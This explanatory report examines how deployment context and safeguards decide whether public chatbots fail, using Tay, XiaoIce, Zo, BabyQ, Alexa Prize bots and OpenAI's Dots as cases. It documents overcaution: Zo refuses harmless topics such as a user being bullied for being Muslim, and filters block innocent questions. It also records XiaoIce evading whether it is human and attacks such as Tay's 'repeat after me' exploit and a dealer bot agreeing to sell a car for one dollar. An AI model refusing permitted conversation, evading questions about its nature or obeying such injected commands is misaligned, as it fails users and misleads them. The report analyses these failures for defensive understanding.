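# How deployment context and safeguards determine whether public chatbots fail

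## What a public chatbot meets after launch

A public chatbot is a program that answers messages from anyone, sometimes after a simple step such as making an account. Companies and public bodies use chatbots to handle refunds, explain city rules, help with homework and keep people company. Most recent ones run on a large language model, software that composes new text instead of picking from prewritten answers.

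Chatbots built on similar technology have fared very differently. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day of its launch in March 2016, while other chatbots have run for years. The language model accounts for some of the difference, but much of the rest may come from the people who write to the chatbot, the software that checks messages and replies, the staff who watch the conversations, and the way the maker launched it.

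### How a chatbot produces a reply

Older chatbots follow scripts, matching a user's question to a known one and returning an answer that somebody wrote and approved beforehand. Chatbots built on language models usually send replies that nobody has read first. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a study for the American research organisation MITRE, contrasts scripted chatbots with those built on language models, whose replies are hard for the operator to predict.

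The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two stages of training that give a language model its abilities. In pre-training, the model adjusts to patterns in an immense number of examples from across the internet. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding replies that people prefer. To answer a message, the software feeds the conversation so far into the model, which computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different replies, and tests before launch cover only a sample of what a chatbot might write.

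Chatting with a model does not by itself change it. A chatbot learns from its users if its maker chooses to collect what they write and use it to alter later replies.

The same report distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. Users interact with the system, so two chatbots that share a model can behave quite differently.

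### One message, layer by layer

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested a small language model with and without filters on 970 prompts. One prompt asked how best to choke an opponent in judo, a harmless question that sounds violent. It comes from XSTest, a test set that pairs safe questions with unsafe ones to check whether a chatbot refuses too much.

An input filter first checks the user's question. Some filters use a list of text patterns. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes JAMN Bot, a student helper that immediately blocks a query if it matches a pattern typical of malicious use, such as an attempt to extract sensitive data. Other filters use a second model. The documentation for Triton AI, a University of California San Diego service, describes one that compares a message with a written policy and returns a verdict. Jev, the filter in Cognetti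 and Krishnamachari's experiment, returns a probability that the message is harmful. It gave the judo question a score of 0.88, so with a cut-off of 0.5, the user gets a refusal.

With that cut-off, the input filter reduced the share of 720 prompts labelled harmful that the model answered from 73.2% to 2.4%. It also raised refusals of the 250 safe questions from 1.2% to 10.8%. Those questions are deliberately confusing, so ordinary users would probably see fewer needless refusals. Answers to prompts labelled harmful were also not always harmful. In a human check of a sample of 40 such answers from the unfiltered model, six were safe.

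An input filter is limited because it acts before there is a reply to judge. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven models. The source datasets labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful reply from any model. A filter that blocks every suspicious message therefore turns away many people who would have received a safe answer.

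If the message passes, the software adds the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. JAMN Bot's prompt instructs the model to use only the text returned by a search of the bot's knowledge base. If the search finds nothing relevant enough, the program sends a fixed refusal without using the model. A system prompt can set a chatbot's topic, tone and character, but the model receives both the prompt and the user's message as text, and the message can contradict the prompt. Stanley and Lettie list a December 2023 incident in which a user got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a new Tahoe for one dollar. For questions where a wrong answer could do serious damage, they advise bypassing the language model and returning text that a person has approved.

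The model then writes its reply. Post-training leads most models to refuse some requests even without other safeguards, but the number varies by model. On the same prompts in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, Google's Gemma models gave harmful replies 5.55% of the time on average, compared with 2.13% for Meta's Llama models. Training is a weaker defence against falsehood, because a model can state an invented rule as fluently as a real one.

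The output filter checks the reply. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tried a version in which Jev blocked only the highest-scoring messages at the input and reviewed the replies to doubtful ones. The plain input filter had blocked "What is suicide?", but this version let the answer through because it was plainly harmless. The judo question failed again because Jev scored the model's answer 0.80 and blocked it. Jev blocked 13 of the 79 replies it reviewed, and a human reader judged seven of those harmful and six safe. That is a poor result for a second filter, although the test covered one product and one small model.

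Some harmful replies contain no harmful words. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, point out that "I agree with you!" is harmful when it follows a hateful remark. They also describe a test in which a person taking OxyContin asked Apple's assistant Siri how many drinks were safe that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the person concluded that drinking was fine until ten. The experimenters rated the potential harm as death. A filter that checks only the reply, as Jev did, would have found nothing harmful in a sentence about an alarm.

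Display comes next, when the operator can add a warning, show the documents behind an answer or offer a human agent. Warnings are popular and easy to add, but Stanley and Lettie note that controlled studies do not support their effectiveness, and suggest that hedged wording inside the reply may work better. Where a reply appears also affects how many people read it. A bad reply on a social network may reach thousands before anyone at the company notices, while one in a private window reaches one person unless that person shares it.

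Operators can use logs to find patterns that no single message reveals, such as one person trying many versions of a forbidden request, or a conversation that grows darker over weeks. This requires messages to be traceable to a user. OpenAI's *safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that businesses building on its models attach a scrambled identifier for each user. Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI stores no messages. According to Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI Previews Privacy-Safe Enterprise Agent Monitoring*, this meant OpenAI could not detect misuse spread over many exchanges. OpenAI is now testing an automated review for these customers. According to its *our commitment to zero data retention*, the review passes on only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer shares more.

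Human reviewers can judge context that software misses, but they are slow and get tired. Having them approve each reply before it is sent removes most of the speed that makes a chatbot attractive, but if they check replies afterwards, users may already have acted on them.

Safety researchers often compare such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, and harm gets through where the holes line up. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* also argues for stacking defences, so that all of them would have to fail before an incident. This reasoning is sound as long as the defences have different weaknesses. An input filter and an output filter that use the same model, as in the judo case, are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

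### Four factors to compare

A chatbot's user population is the people who actually use it, who may differ from those its maker had in mind. Dinan and colleagues advise makers to consider both the intended and unintended audiences, including their size, age, language and understanding of the technology. Some users are adversarial, meaning they deliberately try to make the chatbot produce what its maker does not want. The number of failures also depends on how many harmful requests the chatbot receives. If a filter let through 2.4% of harmful requests, a chatbot that received a hundred of them a day would answer two or three, and one that received a million would answer 24,000.

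Content filtering covers whether a chatbot has input and output filters, what they check and how strict they are. Outsiders can often find out whether the filters exist, but seldom how strict they are. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of such controls, reports that OpenAI keeps the thresholds of its moderation service private and that Anthropic has not published the accuracy of the classifiers that guard its computer-use tool.

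Monitoring means watching conversations after launch, through software, reviewers or user reports, to act on problems. Its value depends on speed and on whether someone has the authority to switch the chatbot off.

Launch conditions are how a chatbot or an update is tested, what limits are placed on access, what is claimed about it, and how hastily it is released. Updates count because a chatbot that has worked well can suddenly fail after one. In January 2024, the delivery firm DPD disabled the AI part of its customer-service chatbot after it swore and criticised the company following a system update.

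The four factors affect one another. A hostile audience tests the filters more often, a small launch is easier to monitor, and a company that promises reliable advice attracts people who will rely on that advice.

### Output failure and deployment failure

An output failure is a harmful, abusive or seriously false reply that reaches a user. It may lead to a deployment failure, which is a withdrawal, an emergency restriction or documented harm. Every large chatbot has output failures. Whether one leads to a deployment failure depends on who received the reply, what that person did with it and how the operator reacted.

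Air Canada's chatbot gave one customer false information about bereavement fares, so he paid too much for his flights. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay more than $600 in damages, rejecting its argument that the correct rule appeared elsewhere on its website. New York City kept its MyCity chatbot online in 2024 even after reporters showed that it gave wrong legal advice on basic topics. A car dealership's chatbot caused a famous embarrassment by agreeing to sell a Tahoe for one dollar, but the incident record lists only a potential financial loss.

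Whether a company withdraws a chatbot or keeps it running is poor evidence of the chatbot's error rate. A company with a brand to protect may pull a chatbot over one viral screenshot that another operator would ignore. Harm to users is even harder to count. Stanley and Lettie found that most reports of damage to users' wellbeing assumed the damage without firm evidence.

### What two chatbots can show

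Their study also shows why a list of failures is not enough to tell whether a safeguard works. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, and kept 52 incidents in which a chatbot's output led to a bad outcome or could have. The sample has no comparison group of chatbots that avoided such incidents. If most of the chatbots in these incidents had lacked an output filter, that would prove little, because the chatbots that avoided incidents might have lacked one too.

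Comparing a failed chatbot with one that fared better helps explain the failure. If the two differ in only one respect, that difference is a candidate cause. Anything they share, such as the underlying model, was not sufficient to cause the failure on its own.

Real pairs of deployments nearly always differ in several respects. Imagine that a bank puts a chatbot on a social network in March, where it insults customers and lasts a week. The bank adds an output filter in May, and in June it puts the same chatbot in its own app, where it runs for years. The anonymous strangers on the social network could explain the whole difference, but so could the filter. The filter is a confound, a second difference that might account for the result. To separate the two, the bank could reopen the social-network version with the filter, or send identical messages to both versions.

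When two chatbots come from different makers, the difference between their models is a common confound. Mishra and colleagues tested seven models and found 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one of them. Of those prompts, 159 drew a harmful reply from exactly one model, and only 18 did so from all seven. Two chatbots could therefore get the same questions from the same users and still fail on different days and over different questions. Chance is another confound, since comparing a single pair of chatbots cannot distinguish a weak safeguard from bad luck.

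### Staged release, and failures that are actions

Dinan and colleagues recommend staged release, which means opening a system to successively larger groups of users, to allow time for investigation. They add that it works best if users can report problems at every stage. For a small demonstration, they suggest passwords, an age limit, a cap on the number of users and the power to revoke access.

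OpenAI's Dots are a current example. They are agents inside ChatGPT that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. OpenAI launched them on September 29, 2026 for Pro and Business Premium subscribers outside the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Pro costs at least $100 a month. In November the company tested Dots with selected subscribers to the $20 Plus plan (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). On December 2 it opened them to all Plus subscribers and to the European countries excluded at launch (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

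Caution was only one reason OpenAI limited the release of Dots. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, says in *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) that Dots need a lot of computing power, and that a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use them. Europe had to wait for regulatory approvals.

A first stage with few problems is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. OpenAI described its Pro users to reporters as "really eager early adopters", and people who pay $100 a month for a tool may have little wish to sabotage it. In November OpenAI also began to route Dots' tasks among different models, so the autumn's Pro users and December's Plus users were different audiences using different versions of the system.

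A Dot's failures can have more serious consequences because it can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. A person can disbelieve a false sentence, but once a Dot has emailed the wrong client, the message is already in that client's inbox. A filter for offensive language would not catch this mistake.

The safeguards therefore have to come before the action. Dots ask the user before they change a password, permanently delete data or install software, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before they act. For purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises payment with a face or fingerprint scan, according to OpenAI's *release notes* (2026). Users can also follow a task as it runs and stop it. These safeguards leave part of the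 monitoring to users, who may review requests less carefully after approving many in a day.

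## Tay, XiaoIce and Zo: one company's chatbots in two countries

Between 2014 and 2019, Microsoft ran three chatbots with the character of a teenage girl, with very different results. XiaoIce opened in China in May 2014 and had 660 million users four years later. Tay, an American counterpart, lasted about 16 hours on Twitter in March 2016. Zo followed in the United States that December and ran until 2019. Because one company made all three, fewer differences could explain these results than in most comparisons: the country, the platform, the filters, and what each chatbot did with its users' text.

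### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft made Tay for Americans aged 18 to 24 and gave it the slang of a 19-year-old. It built Tay from public data that it described as "modeled, cleaned, and filtered", according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, later wrote that the company had planned a lot of filtering, run studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. Microsoft then wanted more people to talk to Tay so that it would improve, and Twitter seemed the logical place to find them, according to Lee's explanation quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas.

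Tay went live on the morning of Wednesday, March 23, on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Anyone on Twitter could write to it, and its replies there were public.

Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00, a thread about Tay appeared on 4chan, an anonymous forum where many users enjoy provoking strangers. For almost six hours, its users baited Tay more or less at random. They got plenty of replies to laugh at, but by Thomas's account they did not corrupt it. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered by accident an undocumented function that made Tay repeat whatever text followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, somebody explained the trick on 4chan.

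Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, an average of about 100 a minute. *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reported that some of them denied the Holocaust and others insulted a prominent female game developer. Tay signed off shortly after midnight. Microsoft deleted many of the offensive tweets and kept the chatbot offline.

A week later, Microsoft accidentally let Tay back onto Twitter, where it got stuck in a loop, tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Fortune (2016) reported that the messages filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers before they stopped and the account became private. One tweet mentioned smoking drugs in front of the police, but the racism did not return. This failure did not require malicious users, and a simple cap on how often the account could post would have contained it.

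### Copying, composing and learning

Headlines at the time told readers that Twitter had taught Tay to be racist. The evidence supports a narrower claim.

Reporters at The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had dictated. Davi Ottenheimer analysed tens of thousands of tweets in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* and found that the offensive ones were almost always dictated, and repeating a sentence on request takes no learning. Readers could easily miss the dictation because people circulated screenshots of Tay's answers without the commands that had produced them.

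Tay composed some of its offensive replies itself. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". It praised Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, in one tweet and insulted her in another, and no user had dictated either. Thomas thought the Gervais sentence looked like the output of a program that combines related topics from a large body of text, sometimes badly. If so, the source material may have been in Tay's data before anyone used it.

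Whether Tay learned from its users is harder to establish. Several accounts of its design suggest that it could. MIT Technology Review (2016) described a system meant to work users' text into its replies and tweets. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) reports that Tay's main database kept growing as it added users' conversations. O'Hara worked at Microsoft Research, though the paper does not present itself as an inside account. On launch day, one of Tay's developers boasted to BuzzFeed that the chatbot got smarter the more people talked to it. Reason (2016) took this as evidence that Tay drew on racist messages when answering other people.

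Tay's design allowed it to learn, but that does not show that learning produced any particular tweet. Thomas at first wrote that dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system and come up again in later conversations, but withdrew the claim after searching for an example and finding none. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* also found it unclear how much Tay had learned. Microsoft's logs could settle this by showing whether an offensive phrase was in the database before launch or came from a user that day. Without them, the best-supported account is that dictation caused most of the worst tweets and that learning may have contributed to the rest.

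### Could Microsoft have seen it coming?

In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Lee apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. Lee also admitted that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but, in a critical oversight, not for this one.

"Coordinated" may be too strong a word. Reason doubted that most of the people involved were working together, and Thomas's timeline suggests that one person found a trick, another posted it on an open board, and anyone who liked the idea joined in. Microsoft could reasonably call an organised campaign bad luck, but strangers sharing a trick that works is ordinary behaviour on the internet, and the developer of any public chatbot can expect it.

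Critics had good reason to think Microsoft should have expected it. Ingram pointed to an earlier Coca-Cola bot that people had abused in a similar way. Ftrain quoted the designer Caroline Sinders, who called Tay's behaviour a design flaw, given Twitter's history of harassment. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue more generally that software that changes in response to its users will sometimes behave in ways its developers cannot predict, so developers should plan for surprises even when they cannot name them. They had published a similar warning in 2008.

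Tay's replies about Gamergate are a further hint that Microsoft had thought about trolls. When users mentioned Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video-game world, Tay sent almost identical replies condemning it. The AI Incident Database records two explanations. A Washington Post writer suspected that staff had begun to edit Tay's tweets during the day, while Gizmodo thought Microsoft had hard-wired the response. If Gizmodo was right, Microsoft had prepared for one well-known group of harassers but left in a command that let them make Tay say anything else.

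Miller and colleagues also argue that people should have watched Tay closely for at least its first 24 hours, and that the public need not have seen any of the offensive tweets. Keeping those tweets from the public would have required somebody to approve tweets before they appeared. Rob Dubbin, who ran a Twitter bot called Olivia Taters and removed its offensive tweets by hand, was shocked at how much Tay posted. His approach would be impossible at that rate, according to an extract from Motherboard's interviews that Boing Boing (2016) published. It would be impossible for one hobbyist, but a reviewer spending five seconds on each tweet could check 720 an hour, so nine reviewers could have kept up with Tay's average output. Microsoft could have paid for those reviewers or made Tay post less.

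MIT Technology Review listed some simpler measures: a set of words to avoid, a block on learning from any single user, and a rule against using newly learned material in public. But the magazine argued that none of these would fix the real problem, which was that Tay didn't understand what it was saying. This is a weak explanation of why Tay failed within a day, because XiaoIce also worked by finding and scoring text and had been running for almost two years.

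### How XiaoIce chooses a reply

XiaoIce's makers explain how it works in Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*. The software begins by filling in what the user has left out. In one conversation, a user wrote that they neither liked nor disliked "him", and XiaoIce replaced the pronoun with the name of the singer they had been discussing. It then estimates the user's mood, intention and opinion, and looks for possible replies in three places:

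- A database of messages paired with replies supplies up to 400 candidates. The pairs come from social networks, forums and news comments, and from XiaoIce's own earlier chats.
- A neural network trained on those pairs writes up to 20 new ones, which helps with subjects that the database covers poorly.
- A collection of sentences from public lectures and news articles supplies up to 400 more.

A ranking program scores each candidate on how well it fits the last message, the whole conversation and XiaoIce's character. For replies from the paired database, the score also reflects how closely the old message resembles the new one. XiaoIce then picks at random among the candidates that score above a threshold. If none does, or if the user's message contains improper content, it sends a reply that a person wrote in advance, such as "let us talk about something else".

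Much of the protection comes earlier, when XiaoIce's makers filter what enters its databases. They remove personal information, inappropriate content, garbled text and anything that does not suit XiaoIce's character. This matters because XiaoIce reuses old conversations, so a rude exchange that got past the filter could influence later replies. By May 2018, its makers had collected more than 30 billion conversation pairs from its chats, and 70% of its replies came from them. Tay apparently had no comparable check on what it picked up after launch.

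For the version of XiaoIce on WeChat, China's main messaging app, the makers also analysed the conversations of millions of people and separated users who swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests from those they considered desirable. Most of the desirable users were young women, so the makers gave XiaoIce the character of an affectionate 18-year-old girl. This may have attracted a friendlier audience, although Tay's similar character did not keep trolls away.

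Zhou and colleagues describe XiaoIce as it was in 2018, which limits the comparison with Tay. When Tay launched in early 2016, XiaoIce was in its third generation and relied on retrieved replies, without the neural network added in 2017. It was therefore a more restricted program than the one in the paper, and some of the safeguards may also have been added after Tay launched.

### What the user numbers measure

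By July 2018, XiaoIce, a chatbot designed to keep people company, had 660 million "active users", by which Zhou and colleagues mean people who have subscribed. An average session lasted 23 turns. The makers had counted nine turns in conversations between humans, and they cite 14.6 for the latest systems built on Amazon's Alexa.

The usage figures show how many people signed up and how long they talked, but not what XiaoIce told them, and the paper gives no rate of harmful replies. In one of the long conversations that the makers present as a success, the user opens by calling XiaoIce stupid and later calls it a liar, and these insults count toward the average conversation length.

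To train the ranking program, reviewers gave a candidate reply zero if it was likely to end the conversation and two if it was likely to drive the conversation forward. For a user who reported stomach pain, the reply "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" got the top score, ahead of a question about drinking hot water. The reply is friendly and would lengthen the session, but it would be a bad answer if the user had appendicitis.

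XiaoIce's makers acknowledge that users might become addicted to it or withdraw from other people. They set a 30-minute limit on each session to force users to take breaks, but this offered limited protection because a user could end a break by typing another message. XiaoIce could also suggest going to bed when someone started a long chat at 2 a.m. Even so, the longest text conversation the makers report in China ran for 29 hours and 33 minutes, with 7,151 turns.

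Some of XiaoIce's answers also fell short of its makers' principles. They write that users should never be confused about whether they are talking to a machine, but in a sample conversation from the same paper, a new user asks whether XiaoIce is human, and it answers that the user will find out after chatting more. It gives a direct answer only when the user asks whether it is a chatbot.

### XiaoIce and BabyQ on QQ

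XiaoIce's most public failure came on QQ, a messaging service owned by the Chinese company Tencent, with more than 800 million users. In March 2017, two chatbots from outside companies began operating in QQ's group chats: XiaoIce, under its Chinese name XiaoBing, and BabyQ, which the Beijing company Turing Robot helped develop.

That summer, users shared politically awkward answers from both chatbots. Asked whether it loved the Communist Party, BabyQ replied "No." *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017) reported that XiaoBing told a user its "China dream" was to go to America. The phrase is President Xi Jinping's slogan for the country's revival, so the answer was an insult as well as a joke.

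BabyQ was already missing from QQ on Wednesday, August 2, when XiaoBing was apparently still there, according to BusinessLIVE's *Chatterbox China chatbots go rogue* (2017). Reuters' *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas* (2017) confirmed that Tencent had taken both offline by the end of the week. Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party* quoted Tencent's statement to reporters that it was adjusting the services and would resume them after improvements. The statement did not mention the chatbots' answers, so the political motive is an inference, though the timing strongly supports it. SBS News' *Chinese chatbots pulled after going rogue* (2017) reported that BabyQ now answered a question about whether it liked the party with "How about we change the topic".

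A chatbot's wish to visit America was reason enough to remove it from QQ, because Tencent answers to Chinese censors and controls what runs on its service. An American company would hardly notice such a remark. Microsoft decided for itself when to withdraw Tay from Twitter, but on QQ the decision was Tencent's. Neither answer contained abuse or obscenity, so a filter for those alone would have let both through.

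The removal was a deployment failure on one platform, and it barely affected the chatbot's total number of users. XiaoIce's makers counted 500 million users in August 2017 and 660 million in July 2018.

### Zo and the cost of avoiding subjects

Zo is the closest comparison for Tay. Microsoft made both for the same country and gave them similar teenage characters, but it made Zo much more cautious. Zo first appeared on Kik, nine months after Microsoft withdrew Tay. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reports that, when asked whether Donald Trump was racist, Zo replied "that kinda language is just not a good look". It also would not discuss Hillary Clinton, Brexit or Black Lives Matter.

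*Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, a Quartz article, reports that this caution extended to many harmless remarks. Its writer chatted with Zo on and off for more than a year, until July 2018. When the writer said "I get bullied sometimes", Zo responded with sympathy and asked what had happened. When the writer added "for being Muslim", Zo said it had no interest in chatting about religion. It brushed off a remark that a song had played at the writer's bar mitzvah, but gave a friendly answer to a mention of church on Sunday. If the user persisted with a subject it was avoiding, Zo left the conversation.

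This is over-filtering, in which a safeguard blocks harmless messages because they share words or subjects with harmful ones. A filter in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment also refused the judo question for this reason. Microsoft would not explain why Zo reacted to "bar mitzvah", but the pattern fits a filter that responds to particular words wherever they appear.

Schlesinger and colleagues explain how such a list produces these results. A simple version discards any message that contains a forbidden string of letters. Some of these strings are just the first few letters of a slur, and they also occur in innocent words. Kazemi, who made a popular filter for Twitter bots, accepted that it would block "homogenous" and "Pakistan" so that it could catch more abuse. That may be acceptable for a bot that posts jokes, but a chatbot that offers friendship to teenagers would turn away a user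 for mentioning her religion or her parents' country, perhaps just when she has described being bullied for it.

Zo's filter still missed some bad replies. In 2017, BuzzFeed News got Zo to call the Qur'an "very violent", according to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits*, and Microsoft said it had corrected the error. Schlesinger and colleagues found a problem that no list of forbidden words would catch. When they asked Zo for its opinion of A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music, it answered "Choctaw", the name of an unrelated Indigenous people in the United States.

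Microsoft adjusted Zo and kept it running. After Quartz asked about its findings, Zo's responses to a few of the words became somewhat milder, though it still would not discuss Islam. The company closed Zo in 2019, more than two years after launch.

### Testing the explanations

National culture, usually the first explanation given for why Tay failed and XiaoIce did not, is much less plausible once Zo is considered, because Americans used Zo for more than two years without bringing it down. Microsoft had presented Tay as a test of whether XiaoIce's appeal would carry over to a very different culture, and *TayTweets with Trolls*, from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, suggests that American attitudes to free speech help to explain the different outcomes. That is plausible if only Tay and XiaoIce are compared. Chinese users, however, were also quite willing to ask the chatbots BabyQ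 and XiaoBing provocative questions. (XiaoIce's makers also list an American version, but they do not name it and it may have been Zo, so it should not count as further evidence.) Americans may still have been more hostile on average. Nobody measured this for Tay, XiaoIce or Zo, although later experiments with the Alexa Prize bots and BlenderBot 3 did measure hostile users.

Censorship could have helped XiaoIce even if Chinese and American users had the same inclinations. People who risk punishment for what they write may be more careful. Platforms may also delete bad exchanges before they spread, which would bias the comparison by making XiaoIce look safer than it was. On QQ, however, the censors' demands made two mild answers grounds for removal. Censorship also does not explain why Zo outlasted Tay.

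Twitter made Tay's failure worse because trolls there had an audience, and each success encouraged the next attempt. Tay was also on Kik and GroupMe, but its notorious replies came from Twitter, where xAI's chatbot Grok later failed too. However, being on a public platform does not by itself explain why some chatbots fail and others survive. XiaoIce joined 1.5 million group chats within 72 hours of its launch and also ran on Weibo, a Chinese social network much like Twitter. Its answers on QQ, a messaging app, became public through screenshots. Zo was also available on Twitter, although Quartz does not report whether it posted there publicly.

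XiaoIce drew most of its replies from past conversations and lasted for years, which suggests that learning from users, another common explanation for Tay's failure, is not enough to make a chatbot fail. What happens to users' messages before a chatbot reuses them seems to matter more. Lauren Kunze, chief executive of the chatbot company Pandorabots, told Quartz that 4chan users had organised several attempts to corrupt its chatbot Mitsuku and failed. Mitsuku could remember details within one conversation, but a human had to approve anything before it was used with everyone. Kunze had a product to promote and Quartz did not test the claim, but it is useful evidence because the attackers came from the same forum that targeted Tay.

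Filtering is the explanation that best fits what happened to all three chatbots. XiaoIce had cleaned databases and handwritten replies, Zo avoided whole subjects, and Tay's filters did not cover a command that let users write its tweets. But Zo also started on a single messaging app with little publicity, and its makers had already seen Tay fail. Any of these differences could partly explain why Zo lasted longer, and its filter may have been stricter than necessary.

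Thomas's timeline comes closest to separating these causes. People from 4chan attacked Tay for almost six hours and, by Thomas's account, achieved little, even though Tay was already public on Twitter with the same filters and capacity to learn that it had later. The worst failures began after they found the command. Thomas worked from forum threads and surviving tweets, without access to Tay's code, and may have missed earlier failures. If the timeline is right, Microsoft could have prevented most of the damage by removing one function before launch, and a reviewer with the authority to switch Tay off could have stopped much of the rest that afternoon.

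## The Alexa Prize bots and BlenderBot 3: measuring hostile users

Two experiments with the public produced figures on hostile users, which are missing for Tay. In the Alexa Prize, university chatbots talked to owners of Amazon's Alexa speakers. In the other, Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to American adults in August 2022. Meta's figures are detailed enough to estimate how much a chatbot's failure rate depends on its audience.

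### Fifteen chatbots behind one phrase

Amazon announced the Alexa Prize in September 2016, challenging university teams to build a chatbot that could hold a good conversation for 20 minutes. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) describes the first contest. A user said "Alexa, let's chat", heard a short introduction, and then talked to one of 15 bots without being told which. Alexa turned the user's speech into text, the team's software wrote a reply, and Alexa read it aloud. Afterwards the user rated the bot from one to five. Between May and November 2017, users talked to the bots for more than 40,000 hours.

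Amazon released the bots in stages. Its employees tried them first, and before the public launch each team received a report on how its bot handled profanity and controversial remarks. In the early months, Amazon sent more users to the bots with higher ratings, so fewer people talked to the poor ones. But ratings measured how much users liked a conversation, so a highly rated bot could still occasionally be offensive.

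### The blacklist and the off switch

Amazon monitored all the bots centrally. Its first system checked their replies against a blacklist of forbidden words, which the teams could also use in their own filters. When the system found an offensive reply, Amazon switched the bot off and notified its team. The team could reactivate it after dealing with the problem, but only once it had been offline for at least six hours. The service stayed open because the other universities' bots could take the calls. The wait left time for testing and gave teams a reason to be careful, since they needed conversations to improve their bots.

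By the time Amazon switched a bot off, at least one user had heard the reply. The list was also a crude detector, since Ram and colleagues found that a long one caught too many harmless sentences and a short one missed too many offensive ones. They also trained classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort text into categories. Their best classifier for profanity caught 90% of the examples, with an accuracy above 97%. For insults, the classifier caught only 40%, probably because people can insult each other without swearing.

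In 2017, a bot told a customer, "Kill your foster parents." The customer complained in a review on Amazon's website, according to Dastin's (2018) Reuters report, *'Kill your foster parents': Amazon's Alexa talks murder, sex in AI experiment*. People familiar with Amazon's investigation told Dastin that the bot had quoted a Reddit post without its context. An Amazon spokesperson suggested "accidental ingestion" of internet material, according to Vice's *Amazon's Alexa told someone to kill your foster parents*. A filter based on a list of swear words would have missed the sentence. Adding "kill" to the list would have caught it, but would also have blocked harmless conversations, including most of those about detective novels.

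Nothing in Dastin's account suggests this customer was provoking the bot. The danger came from the material the teams used. A team at Heriot-Watt University in Scotland found that its bot became nasty after training on Reddit comments. The team steered it away from risky subjects, but it still recited the Wikipedia entry on masturbation to a customer. Another bot described sex using words such as "deeper", which are harmless in other contexts. A person familiar with that incident thought machine learning could hardly catch such language. That was a reasonable view in 2018, before filters built on large language models could classify a word by its context.

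Elizabeth Clark and other members of the 2017 winning team warned the next year's entrants that their bots would offend somebody and go offline, according to an article carried by MacSurfer. Three people told Dastin that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, had sometimes ordered staff to shut down a bot. Amazon called the incidents rare, and Ram and colleagues also write that their frequency stayed low, but neither gives a rate.

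### Blocking James Bond

For the 2018 contest, Amazon supplied a classifier for sensitive content, and some teams refined their word lists. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) describes a bot called Eve that divided its list into three groups: words that are offensive anywhere, words that often appear near offensive language, and words that might upset a particular user. Eve's makers intended it to discuss the last group only with the user's permission.

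The contest's rules covered more than offensive language. According to *CASPR* (2021), a later team's account of its bot, they also required filters for potentially sensitive remarks about subjects including alcohol, finance, medicine, politics and religion. The team drew up a long list of phrases, and users became frustrated when the bot treated a mention of James Bond as a remark about finance and refused to continue.

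Amazon's classifier made similar mistakes. *Viola* (2021), which describes another bot, reports that the classifier flagged "i kicked his butt in Mario Kart" as offensive. To reduce its own false alarms, the CASPR team exempted certain harmless phrases and treated every factual question as safe. The second exemption is risky because people can easily phrase a request for dangerous information as a factual question.

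### How much abuse do chatbots receive?

Estimates of how often users abuse chatbots vary widely. *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019) reports a keyword search of 600,000 conversations with customers in the United States, which found abuse in about 5% of them, most of it sexually explicit. The true share is probably higher, because a keyword search misses abuse phrased in ordinary words. Earlier studies of other chatbots had found 11% and 30%.

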